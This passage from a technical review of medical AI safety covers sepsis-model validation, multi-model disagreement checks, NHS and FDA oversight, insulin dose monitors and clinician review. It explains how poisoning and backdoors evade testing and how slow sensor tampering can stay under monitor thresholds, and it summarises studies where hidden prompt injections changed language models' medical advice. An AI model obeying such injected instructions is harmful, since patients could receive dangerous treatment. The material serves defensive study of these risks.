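independent sites. With a correlation of 0.3, twenty hospitals are worth 20 / 6.7, or about three. Adding more hospitals of the same kind can never take the total above 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3. One hospital with a different record system, equipment supplier and base model could add more than the next hundred like the first twenty.

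### The Epic Sepsis Model

An outside check can still reveal a lot, as one well-known evaluation in medical AI showed. Epic, an American supplier of hospital record systems, added a model to its software to score each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model before independent researchers published a large test of it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) applied it to 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

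The Michigan team measured how often the model gave a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to one without. Chance would give 50 per cent. Epic had reported 76 to 83 per cent, but the team found 63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. It raised alerts in 18 per cent of all stays, and only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis.

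Later work in Michigan found a subtler problem. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the model at different points in a patient's stay. It ranked patients well when the researchers counted scores from the whole stay, but its ranking performance fell to 62 per cent when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and close to chance when they used only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have drawn much of its apparent skill from signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis, such as the tests they ordered, and an alert based on those signs largely repeats the doctor's opinion instead of checking it independently.

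Epic revised its sepsis model in 2022, changing the definition of sepsis and recommending that each hospital train the model on its own patients. Local training should make the model fit each hospital's practice better, but it also makes outside evidence harder to use, because an evaluation at one hospital now tests a somewhat different model from the one used at another. If a hospital also tests the model on its own records, the test data are not independent of the training data unless it obtains test cases elsewhere.

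The Michigan evaluation found the fault because it was broad. It would very probably have missed a backdoor, as would any random test. A trigger that occurs in one in a million stays has only about a 4 per cent chance of appearing among 38,455. Even if one had appeared, one more missed patient would not have stood out among the 1,709 missed.

### MEDLEY and the use of disagreement

A hospital could run several different models on every patient and examine their disagreements, instead of testing a model once. *Leveraging Imperfection with MEDLEY A Multi-Model Approach Harnessing Bias in Medical AI* (Abtahi, Astaraki and Seoane, 2025) proposes such a system. MEDLEY shows the clinician every model's output, with notes on where each model came from, whereas most methods that combine models merge the outputs into one answer. It classes a diagnosis as primary if at least 30 per cent of the models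 return it, as an alternative if 10 to 29 per cent do, and as a minority view if fewer do.

The demonstration sent 12 invented cases to more than 30 language models. Agreement on the leading diagnosis ranged from 48 per cent, for a form of dementia, to 95 per cent. These results show that the software runs and that models differ, but the team did not set out to establish that the software improves diagnosis or safety.

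In their 2026 review of poisoning, Abtahi and colleagues propose MEDLEY to detect tampering. The hospital would first record how often its models normally disagree, then watch for changes, such as a sudden rise in disagreement for one group of patients. It could compare models from different vendors, or the current version of a model with its two predecessors. Abtahi and colleagues describe these configurations as theoretical and "unvalidated". They leave open how many alerts the configurations would raise, how many would be false, and how staff would tell poisoning from a hard case or ordinary drift.

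Comparing two models is a promising way to detect a targeted error in one of them. Suppose a hospital reads 1,000 scans a day, including 20 from a group that poisoning affects, and the models normally disagree on 4 per cent of scans. Over a month, the group's 600 scans would normally produce about 24 disagreements. If poisoning made one model wrong on a further 10 per cent, there would be about 84, far more than chance could explain. Neither model needs to be perfect, and nobody needs to know in advance what the poisoning looks like.

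A backdoor is a harder case, though comparing two models has an advantage over ordinary testing because a clean second model would give a different answer for the patient whose scan contains the trigger. But the proposal relies on patterns across many cases so that clinicians don't have to investigate each disagreement. In this hospital, a trigger that appeared once a week would cause one of about 280 disagreements that week. Someone would have to review all of them promptly to protect that patient.

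Comparing models also works only if they don't share the fault. Abtahi and colleagues argue that models with different designs, training methods and data sources are unlikely to have identical weaknesses. Given the measurements of correlated errors, that is optimistic for leading models, although none of those measurements involved poisoning. Comparing successive versions of one model is an even weaker check, because they usually share most of their training data. If the poisoned records entered that data before the oldest version was trained, all three versions would agree, and the hospital would record their shared error as its normal baseline. If 28 of 30 models descended from one poisoned base model, the clinician's screen would show the two correct models as a minority view.

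MEDLEY's value is limited by how strong the evidence is that its models have separate origins. A hospital could start with two models whose suppliers can show they used different base models and different patient records. A third model of unknown origin might add cost without adding protection.

### Who does the checking

In England, the NHS standard DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer of a health IT system, and DCB0160 applies to the organisation that deploys it, such as a hospital trust. Each body must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with training in risk management, and must keep a hazard log and write a clinical safety case report. The hospital's officer has different interests from the manufacturer's and knows things the manufacturer may not, such as which sensors the wards use and who covers at night.

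This split makes the people doing the two checks independent, but it guarantees little else. A hospital normally starts from the manufacturer's hazard log and safety case, so if the manufacturer never considered poisoned training data, the hospital probably will not either. The hospital also rarely has access to the training records. Neither standard requires an outside body to certify the result, so in practice the two organisations declare their own compliance. NHS England has been reviewing both standards, so a supplier should check which edition applies before starting work.

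The *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* recommends that the manufacturer and the hospital agree who will monitor the model, who will approve changes to it and what fallback will be ready if it deteriorates. It also recommends asking for clear evidence when a manufacturer claims it can integrate and monitor a model without the hospital's help. This advice is sound because each organisation may otherwise assume that the other is performing a duty, which is a common-cause failure.

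In the United States, Shah, Halamka and colleagues (2024) proposed outside testing in *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories*. Such laboratories could supply people and patient data that the developer does not control, which few hospitals can arrange alone. Their independence would depend on how they were set up. If all the laboratories bought records from the same supplier, several favourable reports could depend on one corrupted source. If developers chose and paid the laboratory, they could favour a lenient one. A laboratory that received only the finished model would be limited in the same way as the Michigan team when searching for a rare trigger.

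An international standard for such tests, IEC 63450, is being drafted. DIN, the German standards institute, published the German edition of the draft, *Testing of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), on 24 July 2026 and took public comments until 24 September. The draft is at the stage where national committees comment and vote, so its wording can still change. Its usefulness against tampering will depend mainly on whether it requires test data from a source unconnected with the training data, and whether it requires anyone to show that the two are unconnected.

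## Run-time protection: checks that do not depend on the model

The checks described so far take place before a patient uses the system, and none can cover every input to a flexible model. Another approach is to accept that the model is only partly verified and limit what it can do to a patient. Engineers put a simpler component, which they can verify, between the model and the patient to block or change dangerous output. The protective circuits of the Therac-20 worked this way.

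This only helps if the component is simple. *GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024) describes an automated insulin system designed around this principle. The function that calculates doses in OpenAPS, an open-source insulin system, has 1,192 lines of code, 63 settings and 90 branch points. The GlucOS version has 25 lines, short enough to prove correct mathematically. The proofs also exposed nine bugs in the first implementation, all outside the core algorithms, in places such as the user settings. Verifying only the dose calculation would have missed them.

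### The false reading of 15, check by check

Suppose again that a patient's true glucose is 5.0 mmol/L and someone alters the sensor's message to 15, so the system recommends 3.6 units.

Input authentication establishes where a reading came from. The sensor and the phone share a secret key. For each message, the sensor uses the key to compute a short code from the reading and a running count, and the phone repeats the calculation. If someone has changed a reading from 5.0 to 15, the codes differ and the phone discards the message. The phone also discards an old message that someone resends, because its count is out of date. Authentication doesn't protect against a faulty sensor or the electromagnetic interference that Hallajiyan and colleagues list among the risks to glucose meters. An app's developer may also be unable to add authentication alone, because these apps often accept readings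 from several brands of meter and each manufacturer would have to cooperate.

Plausibility checks examine the value itself. As the hazard analysis showed, a range check of, say, 2 to 25 mmol/L passes the false reading of 15. An attacker doesn't need a value that high to cause harm. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (2024) describes an experiment on a glucose-predicting neural network similar to the one in d-Nav. The simulated attacker replaced low or normal readings with values above 125 mg/dL (6.9 mmol/L) for a fasting patient, or above 180 mg/dL (10 mmol/L) after a meal. If the true value is 5.0 mmol/L, the dose for a reading of 10 would take the patient to 1 mmol/L.

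A rate-of-change check compares each glucose reading with the one before. If it allows a rise of 1 mmol/L in five minutes, about as fast as glucose usually climbs after a meal, the phone rejects a jump from 5.0 to 15 in that time. But an attacker who adds 0.5 every five minutes reaches 15 in 100 minutes without breaking the limit. An attacker who can block messages can also make a sudden jump look acceptable, because after 50 minutes without a reading the check allows a rise of 10.

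A second measurement catches both the jump and the slow rise. If the patient pricks a finger and the meter shows 5.0, one of the two values must be wrong, and the phone can withhold the dose until the patient repeats the test. However, patients would have to prick a finger before every large dose, and many wear a sensor to avoid doing that.

These input checks do not help if the reading is correct but the model is wrong. The table also includes the earlier example of a model that recommends 7.2 units at a true glucose of 15, and a check that recalculates the dose with the hand-written rule.

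| Check | Altered message, sudden jump | Altered message, slow rise | Faulty sensor, slow rise | Correct reading, doubled dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Range of 2 to 25 | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Rate of change | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Finger-prick | Caught | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Recalculated dose | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |

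A dose limit reduces the harm from a wrong recommendation even when nobody knows why it is wrong. If the phone never recommends more than 0.5 units, the patient at 5.0 mmol/L falls only to 3.75, which is low but seldom dangerous. However, a patient who is truly at 15 and needs 3.6 units also gets 0.5, and falls only to 13.75. Repeated doses can also easily defeat a limit on single doses, since seven doses of 0.5 units total 3.5. The software therefore has to limit the total dose over a period, and that limit has to rise when the patient really needs more.

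Finally, the designer has to decide what the system falls back to when a check fails. It could show no recommendation, or ask for a finger-prick and apply the hand-written rule. An automated pump could return to a preset rate or hand control to a conventional program. The requirements that Bagheri and colleagues collected for an artificial pancreas include stopping after a maximum amount, suspending insulin when measured or predicted glucose is too low, and interrupting safely when control is no longer trustworthy. A fallback must be safe for long periods, because someone who can trigger a false alarm can trigger it repeatedly. *DSTAN-Med* (2026), a paper on detecting false medical data, distinguishes covert attacks, which hide a genuine alarm, from disruptive attacks, which cause so many false alarms that staff stop trusting the monitor.

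### A limit that follows a simpler controller

Venugopalan and colleagues found a way to let the dose limit vary with the patient's needs. Their system runs a learned model beside a conventional feedback controller that responds only to what it can measure now. The learned model tries to anticipate meals, and the conventional controller sets the limits:

1. Every five minutes, both calculate a rate of insulin delivery from the same sensor readings.
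2. The software works out how far the learned model's insulin has departed from the conventional controller's over the past three hours.
3. If the difference is within an allowance, the pump follows the learned model. Otherwise, the software brings the rate back to the limit.

The allowance is three hours' worth of background insulin, the amount a person needs even without eating. If the learned model predicts a meal that the patient doesn't eat, the body's steady release of glucose can use up the excess insulin over the next three hours. This works best with a pump, which can withhold background insulin during that time. A patient who has already injected long-acting insulin can't withhold it and would need a tighter limit.

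The team tested the method on 21 virtual patients in an FDA-approved simulator. With the normal learned model and no limit, glucose stayed in the healthy range of 70 to 180 mg/dL (3.9 to 10 mmol/L) 88.44 per cent of the time. They then multiplied every dose by ten. Without the limit, time in range fell to zero, and all the patients had low glucose throughout. With the limit, time in range was 78.22 per cent.

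The limit only slightly reduced the normal model's time in range, to 86.84 per cent, which was still above the 82.48 per cent that the conventional controller achieved alone. This is good evidence that a team can use a learned model without trusting it completely, but only for crude attacks. A tenfold overdose quickly exceeds the allowance. The researchers did not test an attack that kept doses just inside the allowance and timed them to do the most harm. The average also doesn't show how much of the remaining 22 per cent of the time was spent below range, which is the more urgent danger.

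Seven people have used parts of the system. Six used only its low-glucose warnings, and one has used it to deliver insulin since November 2023. None of them faced a simulated attack. The researchers tested a separate check on the pump's own software, using a pump attached to a stuffed animal. The check compared the commands that reached the pump with those the system had ordered, and caught every command the researchers had added, dropped or changed.

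This work is ahead of commercial products, as Mitra and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the automated insulin systems on sale did not use machine learning. Whether that is true depends on the definition of machine learning, since Bagheri and colleagues count a commercial system that uses simple linear regression to predict glucose 30 minutes ahead.

### Monitors that take account of context

A fixed limit ignores the patient's current state. At a true glucose of 15, a dose of 3.6 units is correct, but it could be fatal if 3 units from an earlier injection are still active. Homa Alemzadeh's group at the University of Virginia has built monitors that account for the patient's state. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor placed between the controller and the pump. It applies 12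 rules derived from Leveson's view of accidents as failures of control. One rule forbids an increase in insulin when glucose is below target and falling and the insulin still active exceeds a threshold. Clinicians and engineers can read the rules, and a computer sets the thresholds for each patient using simulated runs in which something has gone wrong.

To test the monitor, the researchers introduced faults into two artificial pancreas programs. They froze values, set them to their maximum or minimum, or added or subtracted errors. Each program controlled ten virtual patients in its own simulator, for 8,820 runs per simulator. A run covered about 12 hours without meals or exercise, like a night after dinner. It counted as hazardous if a measure of risk from high or low glucose passed a set level and kept rising. Without the monitor, 33.9 per cent of runs in one simulator and 39.3 per cent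 in the other became hazardous. In the first simulator, the share ranged from 6.7 to 92.4 per cent between patients.

The monitor scored 0.97 and 0.98 on F1, a measure that combines missed hazards and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. It gave about two hours' warning on average. It raised false alarms at no more than about 1 per cent of the five-minute steps, but a night contains many steps, so 12 and 10 per cent of the runs that never became hazardous had at least one. At that rate, a patient would be woken unnecessarily about once in nine nights.

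A monitor based on simple medical guidelines, which checked whether glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL and changing at a normal speed, did much worse. It missed 32 per cent of the hazards in one simulator. In the other, it missed none but raised an alarm at 99 per cent of the safe steps. Learning thresholds for each patient also helped. For the three patients whose results the researchers published, the patient's own thresholds missed at most 2 per cent of hazards, while thresholds learned from other people missed 21 to 28 per cent.

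Detecting a hazard was easier than preventing it. When the monitor could also correct the dose, it prevented 54 per cent of the hazards and caused eight new ones. Correction has limits because a pump cannot take back insulin it has already given. A decision tree (a learned set of yes-or-no questions) gave earlier warnings on average, but it prevented only 40.3 per cent of the hazards and caused 227 new ones, because it intervened so often when nothing was wrong.

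*KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023) concentrates on the correction. Its system predicts glucose over the next half hour and the next two hours. If either prediction enters the unsafe range, the system plans a gradual path back to safety and calculates the doses needed to follow it. It prevented 92.8 per cent of the hazards in 6,545 simulated runs, compared with 50.9 per cent for a rule-based system. In 11,095 runs that were safe to begin with, it intervened unnecessarily in 5.4 per cent and caused no new hazards.

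The improvement requires a more complex design, since KnowSafe uses neural networks both to predict glucose and to choose doses. The researchers included medical constraints in the training, but like the penalty in the AI Clinician study, these don't rule out any output. They also trained the networks on the same kinds of simulated faults that they used in the test. A manufacturer who used KnowSafe would have a second learned model to verify, and would probably want a fixed dose limit as a backup.

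### When the monitor uses the same false reading

Both Virginia monitors assume that the sensor reading is correct. A monitor that reads the same corrupted sensor as the model adds no protection against the false reading of 15, and may even cause harm. The 2021 rules forbid stopping insulin when glucose is above target and little insulin is active. If the controller somehow withheld insulin from the patient whose true glucose is 5.0, the monitor would treat this as an error. In the experiments, it corrected for too little insulin by giving the maximum dose.

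The objection doesn't apply when the sensor is right and the model is wrong, because the monitor then catches the 7.2 units, whatever caused them. A dose limit that doesn't depend on the reading works whether or not the sensor is right. A monitor can also use information that an attacker on the sensor's radio link doesn't control. For example, it can check whether the readings respond as they should to the insulin already delivered.

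Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues tested part of this idea. They trained a model to predict the next reading from past readings and doses, then added up the differences between prediction and measurement:

S(new) = the larger of 0 and S(old) + |reading − prediction| − b

Here b is a small tolerance that stops ordinary noise from accumulating, and the system raises an alarm when S passes a threshold. Suppose b is 0.3 mmol/L, the threshold is 1, and the predictor expects no change from the last reading. If an attacker adds a further 0.5 to each reading, S grows by 0.2 per step and passes 1 at the sixth reading. The sensor then shows 8.0, and a dose based on it would take the patient to 3.0 mmol/L. That is a serious low, but much less dangerous than the result of a dose based on a reading of 15. If the attacker adds only a further 0.3 each time, the alarm never triggers and the sensor shows 15 in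 under three hours.

In the simulations, the check detected every attack with a low enough threshold, and errors small enough to escape it did not push patients into danger. When the check raised an alarm and the patient did nothing, KnowSafe estimated the current glucose from earlier, trusted readings. It then prevented 88.7 per cent of hazards, down from 92.8. This average obscures a fivefold rise in the share of runs with low glucose, from 0.7 to 3.5 per cent. The monitor therefore still helped when the sensor was corrupted, but only because a separate check had detected the corruption and the earlier readings were sound.

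A second sensor is better evidence than a prediction, provided that an attacker can't control both. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins (2026) studied this in *IoMT-SecAlarmBench*, using heart-monitor recordings from 627 intensive-care alarms. Each recording contained an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, and a pulse signal measured by light through the skin. They altered ten-second segments by computer, so they knew the true signal. When they allowed false alarms on about 10 per cent of normal segments, six detectors caught 89 to 98 per cent of sustained changes to implausible values, but only 38 to 68 per cent of those that stayed within plausible limits. No detector caught more than 20.2 per cent of replays, in which an old, genuine recording replaced the current one.

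When the attacker replayed matching recordings in both signals, or changed the speed of both together, the detectors did no better than guessing. They rated the altered segment as more suspicious than a clean one in 49 to 55 per cent of comparisons. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins conclude that detecting such attacks probably requires information outside the signals, such as cryptographic authentication or a record of which device sent the data.

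The way a system combines two measurements also matters. Hospitals want fewer false alarms, so a monitor may sound an alarm only if both signals agree. In the study, this rule reduced the share of false alarms for a stopped heart that got through from 52 to 4.5 per cent, but the share of genuine ones also fell, from 88 to 65 per cent. The rule also let an attacker suppress alarms by tampering with just one signal. Replaying only the pulse signal silenced 38 per cent of the genuine heart-rate alarms that the rule would have raised, and a coordinated replay of both signals silenced 48 per cent. These percentages come from only 47 segments, so they are rough.

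For insulin, a veto is much less dangerous. If the system gives a large dose only when the sensor and the finger-prick agree that glucose is high, someone who controls only one of them can block insulin but can't cause an overdose. Too little insulin takes days to kill, so the patient usually has time to notice the disagreement and act.

Ugwuabonyi and Perkins also trained a model to decide whether a strange reading was an attack, a fault or a real emergency. It recognised attacks well, with an F1 of 0.97, but identified only 2 of 92 segments containing genuine emergencies and labelled 71 of them as attacks. A hospital that let such a classifier discard suspicious data would ignore many of the patients who most needed help.

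### What a robustness certificate covers

Some methods make the model itself less sensitive to altered inputs. A model is robust at an input if its answer stays the same, or nearly the same, for every other input within a stated distance. Researchers can sometimes prove this, and the proof is called a certificate. The certificate applies to the readings a finished model receives in use, unlike the partition-and-vote guarantee described earlier, which applies to its training records.

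Formal verification can provide such a proof by calculating limits on the output. For the hand-written rule, any reading between 14.5 and 15.5 gives a dose between 3.4 and 3.8 units. For a neural network, a program calculates such ranges for each layer in turn, never making them too narrow. The result doesn't show that the dose is right. The model that learned to double every dose gives between 6.8 and 7.6 units over the same range of readings, so it could receive a certificate for steady output even though its doses are dangerous.

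Randomised smoothing suits networks that are too large for this. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) set out the mathematics in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The system adds random noise to the input many times, runs the model on each noisy copy and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning answer has a probability of at least p, that answer cannot change for any alteration smaller than

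R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) converts the probability into a number of standard deviations. The system estimates p from a sample, so the certificate holds with high confidence instead of certainty. It applies to the vote and not to a single run of the model.

Suppose a model uses 24 glucose readings to determine whether to recommend a correction dose. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 mmol/L and p = 0.99, the certified radius R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16 mmol/L. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the certificate covers a change of up to about 1.16 mmol/L in one reading, or about 0.24 mmol/L in all 24. Changing one reading from 5.0 to 15 mmol/L is a distance of 10, and covering it at the same p would require noise with a standard deviation of about 4.3 mmol/L. A normal reading of 5.0 would then often appear as 1 or 9, and the model could no longer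 identify which patients needed insulin.

Mathematical distance is a poor measure of what a clinician would find plausible. If someone replaces this evening's glucose readings with yesterday's, many values may change by several mmol/L, yet the result looks natural. Errors that alternate between 0.2 up and 0.2 down are mathematically small, but no body produces such a pattern. A small change should also sometimes alter the advice. A patient whose glucose is 3.8 instead of 4.2 may need sugar, so a model that gave the same advice for both readings would be robust but wrong. Robustness certificates are useful against tiny alterations that mislead a model, especially in images, but they don't replace authentication or a second measurement.

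### Instructions hidden in text and images

All these checks rely on the input being a measurement, but a language model can also take a referral letter, a patient's message or a scan. The model receives this material together with the developer's instructions, and nothing in its design reliably separates instructions to follow from material to process. Prompt injection exploits this weakness by placing an instruction in the material. A letter might contain an instruction, invisible to the doctor, to leave out an allergy.

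*Prompt Injection Attacks on Vision Language Models in Oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) is a controlled study of whether instructions hidden in medical images and other inputs can change a model's medical advice. It covered 594 attempts on four commercial models that read both images and text, and all four were susceptible. Some instructions that changed a model's answer were hard for people to see in the image.

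Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated 216 conversations between patients and language models and injected an instruction into half of them. The injection changed the advice in 102 of those 108 conversations (94.4 per cent). In the most dangerous scenarios, which included recommending drugs known to cause birth defects to pregnant patients, it succeeded in 33 of 36.

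The success rates don't predict how often an attack on a current product would work, because neither study involved real patients and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. But in these tests, a model's medical training and built-in refusals were not enough to protect it.

Free text has no equivalent of a range check. A programmer can reject every glucose value below 2 or above 25, but no such limits separate safe sentences from dangerous ones. "Stop taking the tablets" may be excellent advice for one patient and fatal for another. A filter can look for suspicious phrases, but the same instruction can be worded in countless ways, and genuine letters also contain instructions, such as a request to stop a drug before surgery. A filter strict enough to block every instruction would block much ordinary medical correspondence.

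Developers can reduce the danger by limiting what the language model does. In the insulin app, the model could read the patient's description of a meal and return only the grams of carbohydrate. The software would reject any number outside a set range, show the patient the accepted number, and leave the dose to a separate calculation with its own limit. An injected instruction could still change 30 grams to 90, but it could not set the dose to 36 units of insulin. If the app instead displays whatever the model writes, the patient is the only check.

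## Human check: can a clinician catch a corrupted recommendation?

When no software check can block a bad recommendation, the last safeguard is the person who reads it. Many manufacturers therefore describe their software as advisory and write in the risk file that a clinician makes the decision. In the fault tree for the insulin system, every route to an overdose passed through a person who accepted the dose, so a reliable check by that person would block them all. If the manufacturer counts the clinician as a safeguard outside the software, the software might qualify for a lower safety class under IEC 62304 and need less documentation.

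An instruction to review every recommendation is only information for the user, which ISO 14971 ranks last among safeguards.

### What the claim assumes

A wrong recommendation injures a patient only if somebody follows it, so a risk file that relies on a human check calculates

probability of harm = P(wrong recommendation) × P(clinician follows it) × P(harm if followed).

If the manufacturer assumes that clinicians stop nine wrong recommendations in ten, the estimated risk falls tenfold. To stop one, a clinician needs four things:

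- information that the model lacks, or another way to work out the answer
- enough time to use it
- attention, so that they actually notice the error
- willingness to overrule the software.

If each of the four conditions holds 90 per cent of the time when the earlier ones hold, clinicians stop about 66 per cent (0.9⁴) of wrong recommendations, and the remaining third or so reach the patient.

Clinicians often have information that the model lacks. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) discusses the AI Clinician, the sepsis model described earlier. Some fluid losses never enter the electronic record, so the model might recommend more fluid for a patient who a doctor can see already has too much. A doctor may also ignore a bizarre blood result because the sample was probably spoiled, while the model treats the result as accurate.

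The time it takes to check a recommendation is a harder problem. Habli and colleagues describe a dilemma in which clinicians either work out their own answer, so that the software adds little, or accept its advice blindly. This is a little too stark, because a quick glance can catch a wildly wrong dose, though not much else. Habli and colleagues also conclude that nobody can assure the safety of such software in isolation, because the clinician is now part of the system.

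Even a clinician who notices something odd may not act on it, as when the Therac-25 operator at Tyler saw an apparent underdose and pressed the key to proceed.

### The FDA's condition of independent review

In the United States, the human check helps determine whether the FDA regulates the software at all. A 2016 law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency issued on 6 January and reissued with a minor correction on 29 January, explains how it interprets the law's four conditions:

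1. The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sensors or laboratory instruments.
2. It works from medical information, such as a diagnosis, a single test result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional with recommendations and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

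To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers state the intended users and patients, list the required inputs, and explain in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. The software should also show relevant facts about the patient, including any "missing, corrupted, or unexpected input data values". These recommendations are not binding, and a developer may enable independent review in another way.

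The insulin app remains a device. The guidance classifies a similar dose calculator as a device because its user is a patient and the decision is time-critical. A sepsis alarm is also a device. But software that reads a hospital patient's daily blood results and suggests several intravenous fluids can fall outside the definition. The FDA also does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Both the fluid software and the antibiotic software could use a machine-learning model.

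For software outside the definition, the FDA does not review a risk file before release, and the cybersecurity duties for cyber devices do not apply. The clinician's review therefore has to provide much of the protection that regulation would otherwise provide.

The FDA recognises that people tend to accept a machine's suggestions too readily, which it calls automation bias. A clinician may follow wrong advice or fail to act because no advice appeared. The agency believes urgency makes this worse, so it does not exempt time-critical software from regulation as a device. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, explains that the January revision removed the time-critical test from the third condition for exemption but kept it in the fourth. The agency still has not made clear which decisions count as time-critical,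 according to *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington. The FDA's examples settle only the extremes. Software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours remains a device, while the FDA would not enforce the rules against software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant.

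The fourth condition's weakness is that it concerns what the developer intends and discloses. The FDA says some developers may need usability tests, but it sets no minimum share of wrong recommendations that clinicians must catch. Disclosure also does little to reveal tampering. In one FDA example, a model trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites remains a device partly because doctors get no details about whether its development and validation data were independent. Doctors should have those details, but they would be the same if somebody had altered 250 of the records.

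A fault in QRISK2 lasted seven years despite review by doctors. A GP could have found it by typing in the patient's details and comparing the scores, but most of the wrong scores probably looked plausible and led to the same treatment as the correct ones would have. The FDA includes a similar cardiovascular risk calculator in its examples of software it would not regulate.

### An experiment with a biased model

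*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) examined how bad advice affects clinicians. The randomised study included 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each participant read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

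Participants first saw two cases without a model. They then saw six more with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. About half also saw explanations, which were images marking the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. Except for the first, each accuracy below is the baseline plus the reported change.

| What the clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from baseline, in percentage points |
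|---|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Standard model with explanations | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | 63.9% | −9.1 |

The biased model did about four times as much damage as the standard model did good. If a hospital's model gave biased predictions in a fraction x of cases and standard ones in the rest, the gain and the loss would cancel out when

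2.9 × (1 − x) = 11.3 × x,

which gives x ≈ 0.20. If more than about one case in five were biased, clinicians would do better without the model.

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a case in which a model diagnosed pneumonia by relying on signs of age, such as bone density. Pneumonia is a believable diagnosis for an elderly patient who is struggling to breathe, so the answer alone would not have alarmed anyone, but the explanation should have, because it clearly marked areas outside the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. Training-data poisoning could produce the same behaviour, and a clinician would have no way to tell it from unintended bias.

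The study is strong evidence that having the relevant clinical information does not reliably protect clinicians from a plausible wrong answer. However, the fall of 11.3 points is not the share of the model's errors that clinicians missed, because they would have got some cases wrong without any model. It also does not predict what would happen on a ward, where clinicians can examine the patient but have less time. The model analysed X-rays, so it would count as a device, and the study did not test the kind of software the FDA leaves unregulated.

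### Whether explanations help

Many developers hope that explanations will help clinicians spot a model's mistakes. In the Jabbour study, explanations of the biased model improved accuracy by 2.3 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The true effect could be slightly harmful, or it could recover more than half of the accuracy lost to the biased model. The researchers concluded that explanations did not mitigate the harm, which fairly describes their result, but the interval is too wide to show that explanations are useless.

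Other research gives little reason to expect clinicians to catch a corrupted recommendation. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with the model's prediction, then to 88.5 per cent with an explanation added, but the second rise was not statistically significant. The reviewers rated only eight of the studies they covered (15.7 per cent) as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, a survey of 97 clinicians, respondents rated the explanations highly for trust, which would be a concern if the model were wrong.

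Some studies cannot show whether clinicians would catch a corrupted recommendation. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, used only cases in which the advice was correct, and acknowledges that wrong advice could impair performance.

Some evidence suggests that explanations can help. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, people without medical training interpreted radiology reports. Where both they and the model had been wrong, seeing the explanation of the model's mistake moved their judgement towards the correct answer, possibly because it made them reconsider. Clinicians know more, but they also have less time and more confidence in their first impression, so the result may not apply to them.

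Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, use system-theoretic analysis, which treats accidents as failures of control. They model the clinician and the diagnostic software as two controllers that exchange information. They found 12 unsafe control actions, such as accepting a diagnosis without checking it, and 22 scenarios that could lead to them. The analysis also covers clinicians dismissing the software when it is right, a failure that risk files miss if they consider only excessive trust.

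One proposed interface explains each diagnosis using several methods and displays a score for how well the explanations agree. A low score prompts the clinician to look more closely. Its designers tried the score on 40 images of moles and melanomas. For two methods that highlight parts of the image, the score is the area that both highlight divided by the area that either highlights. It averaged only 0.13, with a variance of 0.01. Two methods based on visual concepts agreed better, averaging 0.70 on a different scale.

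Hagiwara and colleagues treat a score of 0.4 or less as low agreement. Given the average and variance they report for the highlighting methods, at least four images in five would score that low, and clinicians would soon learn to ignore a warning that appeared that often. Their example of a worrying case, an unusual mole that the software called melanoma, scored 0.363, far above the average. The team does not report whether diagnoses with low agreement were wrong more often than the rest.

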